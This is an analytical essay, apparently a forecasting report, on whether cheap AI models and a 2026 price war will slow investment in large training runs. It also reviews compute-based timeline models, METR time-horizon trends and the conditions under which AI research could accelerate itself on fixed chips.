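The 2025 total comes from Tom's Hardware, and the plans for 2026 are the sum of figures that Fortune collected. The Next Web reported in October that, by Bloomberg's count, these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including some unrelated items. The forecast for 2027 rose by 14% between July and October 2026, during a price war in which the average price of a token fell by about half, so falling prices had evidently not yet changed what analysts expected these companies to build. But according to IEEE Techblog's *Cheap Chinese AI Models* (2026), the spending had used up most of the companies' free cash flow.

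Jefferies, the investment bank, has argued that cheap models will make much of this capital worthless, but it was more optimistic at first. In June, after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the bank expected cheaper models to increase demand for hardware through the Jevons paradox, the Beijing Bulletin reported. It saw "zero sign of AI capex slowing" and added two memory-chip makers to its recommended share portfolios. According to ANI's *Jefferies Warns AI Malinvestment, Not Chip Supply, Could End Tech Rally* (2026), Jefferies also warned in the same research that investors might suddenly realise that hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic would never earn a return, and that arrangements such as Nvidia financing OpenAI's purchases of Nvidia chips would worsen the resulting shortage of funds.

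By late July the bank was predicting "massive capital destruction" in the United States as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models, according to Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks 'Massive Capital Destruction' as China Gains Edge* (2026). The bank said this had always been its main expectation. The two forecasts are compatible, because cheap models could multiply the use of AI and the sales of memory chips while competition kept data centre owners from making a profit.

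A later report is harder to reconcile with the one from June. 华尔街见闻's *小模型本地部署“抢走”云端算力需求，万亿美元数据中心资本开支面临考验* (2026) reports that Jefferies now expected companies to run small models on their own machines, leaving some large data centres stranded. Jefferies cited *Intelligence per Watt*, a study from Stanford and the company Together AI, which found that small models need 50–85% less energy and compute. If every task moved to such models, usage would have to grow between twofold and nearly sevenfold to keep total compute the same. Goldman Sachs estimates that demand for tokens rose about 18-fold in 2026, well above that range, although the estimate relies partly on unrepresentative data from OpenRouter.

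Jefferies also cited an index of waiting times at Anthropic's servers, from which the firm Swerve Research Technologies inferred that utilisation in September was 26% below its peak early in the year. This does not necessarily mean that demand fell, because Anthropic was adding chips throughout this period. Its compute expense nearly tripled between the first quarter and the third. Even if Anthropic paid so much extra for short-term rentals that its capacity only doubled, servers that were 26% less busy would have done about 1.5 times as much work.

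Jefferies made a stronger case in its October report, which ServerNews' *Jefferies* (2026) summarises. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had $2.3 trillion of contracts for future cloud services, about half of them with OpenAI and Anthropic. That half equals more than ten years of the two laboratories' combined revenue at the third-quarter rate. Jefferies argued that token prices had fallen too far for anyone to keep assuming that language models would ever be profitable. It also found that the four largest hyperscalers' annual profit had risen by $222 billion, while their non-operating income had risen by $224 billion. That income probably includes gains on their stakes in AI companies. If so, a fall in the value of OpenAI and Anthropic would hurt the hyperscalers' profits as well as their order books.

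Anthropic's adjusted profit is evidence against the claim about profitability, but risk is still concentrated in two customers. Stranded data centres would at first make training runs cheaper, because rents would fall. If rents halved, a $2.4 billion run would cost $1.2 billion, and any developer who still had money could train a larger model than before. Some years later, the supply of computing power would shrink as chips wore out and nobody replaced them.

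### The fall in AI shares

Investors lost confidence in the autumn. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the chance that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Later that month the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. It thought the financing had become so circular and opaque that trouble in one place could easily spread. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

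Share prices have been a poor guide to this before. After DeepSeek's R1 appeared, investors decided "somewhat prematurely", according to *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025), that the case for heavy investment had collapsed. Capital spending then rose. The 2026 fall is more serious because the companies now depend more on lenders. Still, higher interest rates alone would not change much. Paying off a $10 billion data centre over five years costs $2.31 billion a year at 5% interest and $2.57 billion at 9%, only 11% more. Lenders would do far more harm by refusing to lend. The forecasts for 2027 were made before the November fall, so they don't show whether it changed anyone's plans.

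### Other reasons for a smaller or later run

If the largest runs stop growing in 2027, many people will conclude that they stopped paying. Several other causes would produce the same result, but outsiders could tell some of them apart:

| Cause | What outsiders would probably see |
|---|---|
| Poor returns | Laboratories cut their research budgets and chip rents fall |
| Better methods | Runs stay small while new models keep improving |
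| Too few chips or too little power | Laboratories pay a premium for whatever they can rent |
| Scarce credit | Even profitable laboratories cannot sign new long contracts |
| Delay for safety | A laboratory with money and chips postpones a run and says why |

Anthropic's situation in late 2026 looks most like a combination of better methods and too few chips. Its models improved although most of them used less than 10^26 FLOP, and it paid extra for half of its compute. Follower companies in China face a different shortage, caused by American export limits, which might delay Z.ai's next model into 2027. Power is becoming a political as well as a technical problem. ServerNews notes that Google, Meta and Microsoft have backed a commitment to pay the full cost of the energy infrastructure their data centres need. That raises the cost of compute for every purpose, including runs that would otherwise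 be profitable.

Anthropic has also deliberately postponed a large pretraining run until January 2027. Nesov cites Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists the delay among the company's voluntary steps towards slower development. Nesov expects the run to produce a model bigger than Fable, and the estimate of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP is for this run. Lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay, since $2.4 billion is less than 2% of the cash, investments and credit that Anthropic had available in September.

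More delays of this kind are possible. According to Rijo, Anthropic says in its amended filing that it may "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy recognises a dramatic acceleration of research by AI, which could trigger extra safety rules. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down much unless its competitors do too.

Commercial weakness does not explain Anthropic's caution, since its revenue was growing by 47% a quarter and it was signing contracts for more compute. A company with disappointing sales might use safety as an excuse to spend less, and Jefferies's report on small models listed calls for a slowdown by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among the signs that the industry was less confident than its investors. But if Anthropic starts the postponed run in January at anything like the size Nesov expects, it will be paying for a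 much larger model during a price war. Under the fifth premise, developers will stop doing this.

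## How cheaper training changes forecasts of advanced AI

If developers stopped paying for larger training runs, models would still improve as long as researchers kept finding better methods. How much the halt would delay superintelligence depends on how much of the expected progress comes from larger runs. Many forecasters estimate how much effective compute a system of a given ability would need, project how fast effective compute will grow, and calculate the year when it will reach that level.

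### From effective compute to a date

Effective compute grows when developers spend more, when chips perform more operations per dollar, and when algorithmic efficiency improves. Spending and chip performance together determine training compute. If training compute grows c-fold each year and efficiency grows a-fold, effective compute reaches M times its present level after

log(M) / log(c × a) years

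Suppose an advanced system needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest runs. (The figure is only an illustration.) The wait depends on both growth rates:

| Training compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 2.2 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 |
| No growth | 16-fold | 2.5 |
| 1.37-fold | 6-fold | 3.3 |
| No growth | 6-fold | 3.9 |
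| No growth | 3-fold | 6.3 |

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, the system arrives in 2.2 years. By then, the largest training run uses about 20 times as many operations as today's, and training methods are about 49 times as efficient. If today's largest run uses 10^26 FLOP, the larger run would cost about $3.3 billion at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, and less if chips got cheaper.

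If compute stops growing, the wait rises to 3.9 years, a delay of 1.7 years. If efficiency gains also slow to threefold a year, the wait is 6.3 years. So a forecaster who expects money to run out also has to estimate whether research will slow too.

Compute grows even on a flat budget, because chips keep improving. The 1.37-fold row uses the growth in operations per dollar that Hao and Merrill assumed. If efficiency still grew sixfold a year, a developer that never raised its budget would reach the target in 3.3 years, about a year later than one whose compute grew fourfold a year.

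With a faster efficiency trend of 16-fold a year, the system arrives in 2.5 years even if compute doesn't grow. But 16-fold is the lower end of MIRI's estimate for catch-up progress. A forecast of an ability that no model has yet should use the rate at the frontier, which is probably slower.

The amount of effective compute the system would need is even less certain than the growth rates. If it needed a million times today's level, every wait in the table would double, as would the delay caused by a halt in compute growth.

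### How forecasting models treat investment and efficiency

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train advanced AI. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years. All nervous systems over the course of evolution might have performed 10^41 FLOP in total. Cotra put most weight on estimates between these two, based on how much training a neural network comparable to the brain would need. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the lower figure, so that much compute was not enough to produce advanced AI, at least with the methods of 2024.

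Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of GDP. Cotra also assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Neither trend depended on AI revenue or on how much compute researchers had. Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, was around 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved it to about 2040.

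Halving every two years is an efficiency gain of 1.4-fold a year. In the example above, with compute growing fourfold, the wait at that rate would be 4.0 years instead of 2.2. Much of the difference between an old forecast and a new one can therefore come from the efficiency rate.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, also for Open Philanthropy, added feedback from AI's abilities to investment and research. It links effective compute to the share of cognitive work that AI can do. Investment speeds up once AI can do a noticeable part of that work, but the model's user chooses this threshold instead of taking it from any company's accounts. AI systems then help with research on chips and algorithms. More chips can run more AI researchers, so efficiency depends on compute.

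Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes AI more efficient, and both raise effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can automate and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise people's consumption over time, so investment depends on how much AI adds to the economy.

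*GATE* is a poor test of the claim that larger runs will stop paying for themselves, because it uses a planner to make investment decisions. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition, so the basic version has no rivals who copy the leader and undercut its prices. The planner will pay for an AI model that benefits society even if its developer would lose money on it. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research by an amount the user chooses. This is the closest *GATE* comes to representing the free-rider problem of distillation. Another option makes investors uncertain how much compute automation requires and lets them learn from results. *GATE* also treats algorithmic progress as a single number, so it cannot represent methods that help large runs more than small ones.

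The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a model of how AI automates its own development. In the August 2026 version, the main milestone before full automation is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers. The group estimates the effective compute this requires by extrapolating one of three measures: how much AI speeds up programmers, the length of the tasks AI can complete, or the leading developer's revenue.

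The simplest calculation uses the programmers' speed-up, which the group calls uplift. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. Kokotajlo thought each doubling took five months, so the Automated Coder would arrive about 21 months later, in May 2028. If each doubling took 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, it would arrive about six months earlier.

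A price war would affect the revenue method most. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extrapolated that relation to the revenue they expected at the milestone. If competition halves the price of AI and customers don't buy much more, revenue will rise more slowly as capability improves. The method would predict a later date even if models were improving as fast as before. The forecasters partly allowed for this by assuming revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's tenfold record.

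Revenue in this model is only an indicator of capability. The forecasters set the growth of compute as an input, so it does not fall if AI companies lose money. Replying to a reader about an earlier version, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in compute and in the number of human researchers slows over the forecast period. Efficiency depends on research, which uses people, AI systems and compute for experiments.

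| Model | Does investment respond to revenue? | Does efficiency depend on compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | No, spending follows a fixed path | No, it follows a fixed trend |
| Davidson, 2023 | Partly, it speeds up once AI is useful enough | Yes, because AI helps with research |
| GATE, 2025 | It responds to the output of the whole economy | It responds to spending on research |
| AI Futures, 2026 | No, the growth of compute is an input | Yes, through experiments and AI researchers |

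### When efficiency itself depends on compute

The rows of the first table with no growth in compute are based on the assumption that researchers can keep finding better methods on the same chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead assume that compute for experiments limits research, and work out how much a compute slowdown would then matter. They measure a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

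They start from two observations about 2019 to 2025. The time horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months, and so did OpenAI's compute for research and training. Their model has two equations. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, A algorithmic efficiency and E the compute used for experiments. Then

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second, which comes from the economics of research, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

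If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. At any faster pace, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for, and at any slower pace the reverse would happen. If training and experimental compute also keep the same proportions, the growth of the time horizon is

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

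where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, ε must have been constant too. Future growth of the time horizon is then proportional to future growth of compute. If compute used to grow fourfold a year and slows to twofold, its growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale, and the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven. An increase of 64-fold would take seven years instead of three and a half.

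Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same methods and differ only in compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a slope (ε) of about 0.45. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and tests, and 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced its size against its amount of training text. But the evidence covers only two families, many of the time horizons are estimates from other tests, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

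The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, which news reports published in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. A model with a time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

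Two of their checks test how much the result depends on its assumptions. Counting human researchers as well as compute changes it little, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes much more if the flattening at the top is real and each further increase in compute extends the time horizon by less. In that case, the delay to a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven.

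Applying the same equations changes the result of the 1,000-fold example. Suppose a developer's budget stays flat, its chips improve 1.37-fold a year, and efficiency gains start at sixfold a year but research needs ever more compute to sustain them. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value and λ between 0.5 and 1, reaching 1,000 times today's effective compute takes about seven to nine years, two to three times as long as the 3.3 years in the table.

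The paper's model excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research by improving algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. In its second equation, research depends only on experiments, so a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips to run experiments on. The authors acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins. The next section discusses whether one could begin.

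### The time-horizon trend in November 2026

METR, the organisation that developed the time-horizon measure, times skilled people on software tasks. It runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people take. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

The trend has become steeper:

| Published | Doubling time | Growth per year |
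|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The middle figure, about six and a half months for the whole period since 2019, comes from METR (2026). The latest comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR has counted a month of work as about 167 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. Whitfill and colleagues' trend line, before accounting for any slowdown, reached the same level in 2029.

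Under their rule and with the newer figures, if the growth rate of compute halved immediately, the doubling time would rise to 7.2 months and the month-long task would become feasible around June 2028. That is five years earlier than their slowdown forecast of 2033, because models are now much closer to the milestone and improving faster.

Faster growth in compute probably explains only part of the steeper trend. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so a developer's time horizon should double about as often as its compute. Anthropic's bill for compute rose from about $3 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, the time horizon would double about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months METR found. The comparison is rough because the bill includes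 serving customers and some expensive short-term rentals. Reinforcement learning and help from AI in research could account for the rest.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how hard it is to forecast even one year of this trend. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The figure for a model released two and a half months earlier was about five hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast but was measured on different, harder tasks.

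Statistical problems affect the level of the time horizon more than its rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the figures for how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error of that size would move a forecast date by only about four months.

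Equal multiples of the time horizon do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks which take them 30. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this effect may have exaggerated past progress but should not distort an extrapolation from 27 hours. Epoch AI found that several kinds of accelerating curve fit the METR data well, and the dates they imply differ more the further the curves are extended.

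A more serious problem is what the tasks leave out. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most are self-contained exercises in software, machine learning or security, with answers that a program can check. The people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the project, so an eight-hour task resembles a new freelancer's first day more than an experienced employee's normal workday. Models do noticeably worse when a person judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

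*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance in their own research. At 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from capability scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI's performance on real work improved at the same rate as its test results, a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 18 months. Naam finds that performance on real work improved more slowly between June and October 2026, so the gap was growing. Some of the gap may come from estimating time horizons from other scores, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an AI with a month-long time horizon can replace an employee for a month.

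### Counting efficiency twice

A trend in what models can do already includes the effects of everything that made them better. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets all contributed to that growth. A forecaster who extends the trend and then moves the predicted date earlier because training is getting cheaper counts the effect of cheaper training twice.

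With ε at 0.45, a sixfold efficiency gain lengthens the time horizon about 2.3-fold. A forecaster who makes this mistake multiplies a trend of tenfold a year by 2.3 to get 23-fold, which brings the month-long task from nine and a half months away to seven. The adjustment would be right only if efficiency were about to improve sixfold faster than it did during the years the trend is based on.

A compute-based forecast can contain the same error. Fourfold growth in training compute already includes the effect of better chips, so multiplying it by 1.37 for chip performance counts that effect twice. Because part of the historical efficiency gain appeared only as runs grew, a forecaster who keeps the full sixfold rate after compute stops growing may be too optimistic.

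The AI Futures Project found and corrected an error of this kind in August 2026. Its model had treated progress at the time as the work of human researchers alone. AI was already helping, so effective compute was growing faster than the model assumed, and the model overestimated how much capability each increase in effective compute produced. The model then added AI's help when projecting future progress, so it predicted the Automated Coder too early.

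### Forecasts published in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times during the year:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About January | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder | Halstead 60% by January 2030 |
| August | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
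| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |
| November | AI better than top experts at nearly all cognitive work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone comes after the Automated Coder. At that later point, a company would prefer AI systems doing research without humans to the best human team working without AI.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasts moved in April because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from five and a half months to four, and Eli Lifland's to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the requirement from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks. With a four-month doubling time, this threefold reduction brings the target about six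 months closer. The group also mentioned that Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year.

Investment played a smaller part. In August, Brendan Halstead noted that the model's compute figures dated from the previous December and that spending plans had since become more ambitious, which was a reason to expect earlier dates. Lifland saw a reason for later dates, because the model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and data might prove harder to obtain.

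Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based the November revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* mainly on one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times that pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

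This had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Adding a milder speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further speed-up from AI, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

This large revision depends heavily on one uncertain number. At the bottom of METR's range, the same 80% share would mean that AI accounted for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Even the researchers who saw that evidence found more than one plausible interpretation for much of it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling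 might contain errors.

The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and it assumes a rate of compute growth. These dates therefore can't be used to test the claim that cheap models will ruin the market for expensive ones. Someone who expects investors to withdraw can enter less compute, accept the rest of the model, and get a later date.

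The length of the delay depends on when the money runs out. In the 1,000-fold example, with efficiency still rising sixfold a year, the system arrives 1.7 years later if compute stops growing today, about 11 months later if it stops in a year, and less than two months later if it stops in two years. Because Anthropic has long contracts, a commercial failure might not reduce its compute for some time. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, that reduction would come too late to make much difference. If Naam is right that AI's performance on real work lags far behind its performance on tests, more of the remaining progress would have to come after the money runs out.

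## Whether AI research can advance without more compute

In a software-only acceleration, better algorithms make AI systems cheaper to run and more capable, and those systems then find further improvements faster, using only the chips that laboratories already have. Many writers call the extreme form of this an intelligence explosion. If one began, the argument from cheap models could be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive, even if it is right about the market.

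### When research speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems can do all the work of human researchers. If a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, a method that doubles the systems' efficiency lets it run twice as many of them. The larger workforce should find the next improvement sooner. However, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

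The research equation from the previous section covers both effects if research labour, R, takes the place of experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

As before, A is efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, while λ now applies to extra researchers. (It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.) On fixed chips, R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives

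growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, efficiency grows faster as it rises. The usual way to write this condition is r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than enough to supply the next doubling.

In this table, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency about 1,000-fold, which is the target from the previous section's example:

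| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

If r stayed at 2, the equation would give infinite efficiency after about 20 months, so r has to fall at some point. One reason, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that some kinds of improvement have a ceiling. If a training run uses 40% of its chips' maximum speed, better programming can make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

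*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, the ten doublings take 4.1 years, compared with five years at exactly 1. Progress would technically be explosive, but for several years it would look much like a steady trend. The interval is wide mainly because researchers disagree about how fast efficiency has been improving. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

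Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point increase would raise research productivity 2.4-fold, but self-sustaining acceleration would require a fourfold rise. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain per point has been increasing. The calculation also dates from September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

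### Substitutes and complements

In the derivation of r, labour is the only input to research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Adding many more researchers without more chips may therefore speed up research only a little.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Giving compute, K, and labour, L, equal weight, a standard formula for research effort is

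effort = (½ × K^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

With the same compute, extra research labour multiplies effort by these amounts:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double research effort. The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ as well as r. If labour and compute are substitutes, r has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs matter equally, r has to exceed 2. If they are complements, no positive value of r is enough, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

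Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do only some research tasks and that tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research can go at most about six times as fast as it would with people alone, however many AI systems the laboratory runs. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. An explosion therefore requires AI to keep taking over new tasks as well as becoming more efficient. Using the trend in time horizons, Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations.

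Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. But Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and deliberately leaves out the compute they need for experiments. Including that compute would add another possible bottleneck, which can only lower the 49%.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over this period while researchers became more expensive. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

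Their simpler version compares the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. It gives σ = 2.58, so researchers could make up for scarce chips fairly easily, for instance by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully.

The other version measures research compute in experiments close to the size of the largest model. An experiment at that scale used far more operations in 2024 than in 2016, so its price rose faster than wages even though each operation became cheaper. This version estimates the elasticity σ at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not advance research unless they also get more large experiments.

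The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, which helps to explain why it fits the data so closely.

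The assumed ratio may be wrong even for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used about as much compute as the final training runs of its released models, or more. If companies used a growing share of their compute for experiments over the decade, the estimate near zero is unreliable.

### How large an experiment has to be

Whether AI researchers could work with few chips depends on how much they can learn from small training runs. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, identifies this as a key question in a guest post for Epoch AI. If the most important improvements appear only in large models, AI progress sped up by software alone soon runs short of compute.

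Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the historical gain in efficiency came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. They conclude that such gains require continued investment in compute. Getting the full benefit does require it, but discovering a method may take much less compute than exploiting it. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. One modern chip can do 10^15 operations in well under a minute, so a researcher could have seen from tiny runs that the Transformer was better and that its advantage was growing with scale.

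The other change, training models on more text relative to their size, was harder to find. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers recommended too little training text for the size of the model, a mistake that made almost no difference at the scales they had tested. DeepMind corrected it in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took so long partly because the error did not matter until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it took many large runs. An AI researcher restricted to small experiments might have missed it too.

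Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation in their second version. If runs one-thousandth the size of the largest model give reliable results, a laboratory can do 1,000 times as many useful experiments. This does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. The fixed 1,000-fold gain speeds up research once, but adding more AI researchers then runs into the same shortage of compute. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from ever-smaller ones.

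*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute that went into developing each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Barnett nevertheless concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which supports the view that a good deal of research can continue on existing chips for some time. But if the doubling continued, a comparable discovery would take 32 times as much compute after five years, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could make far fewer such discoveries.

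### What laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if people did the rest at their old pace. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger.

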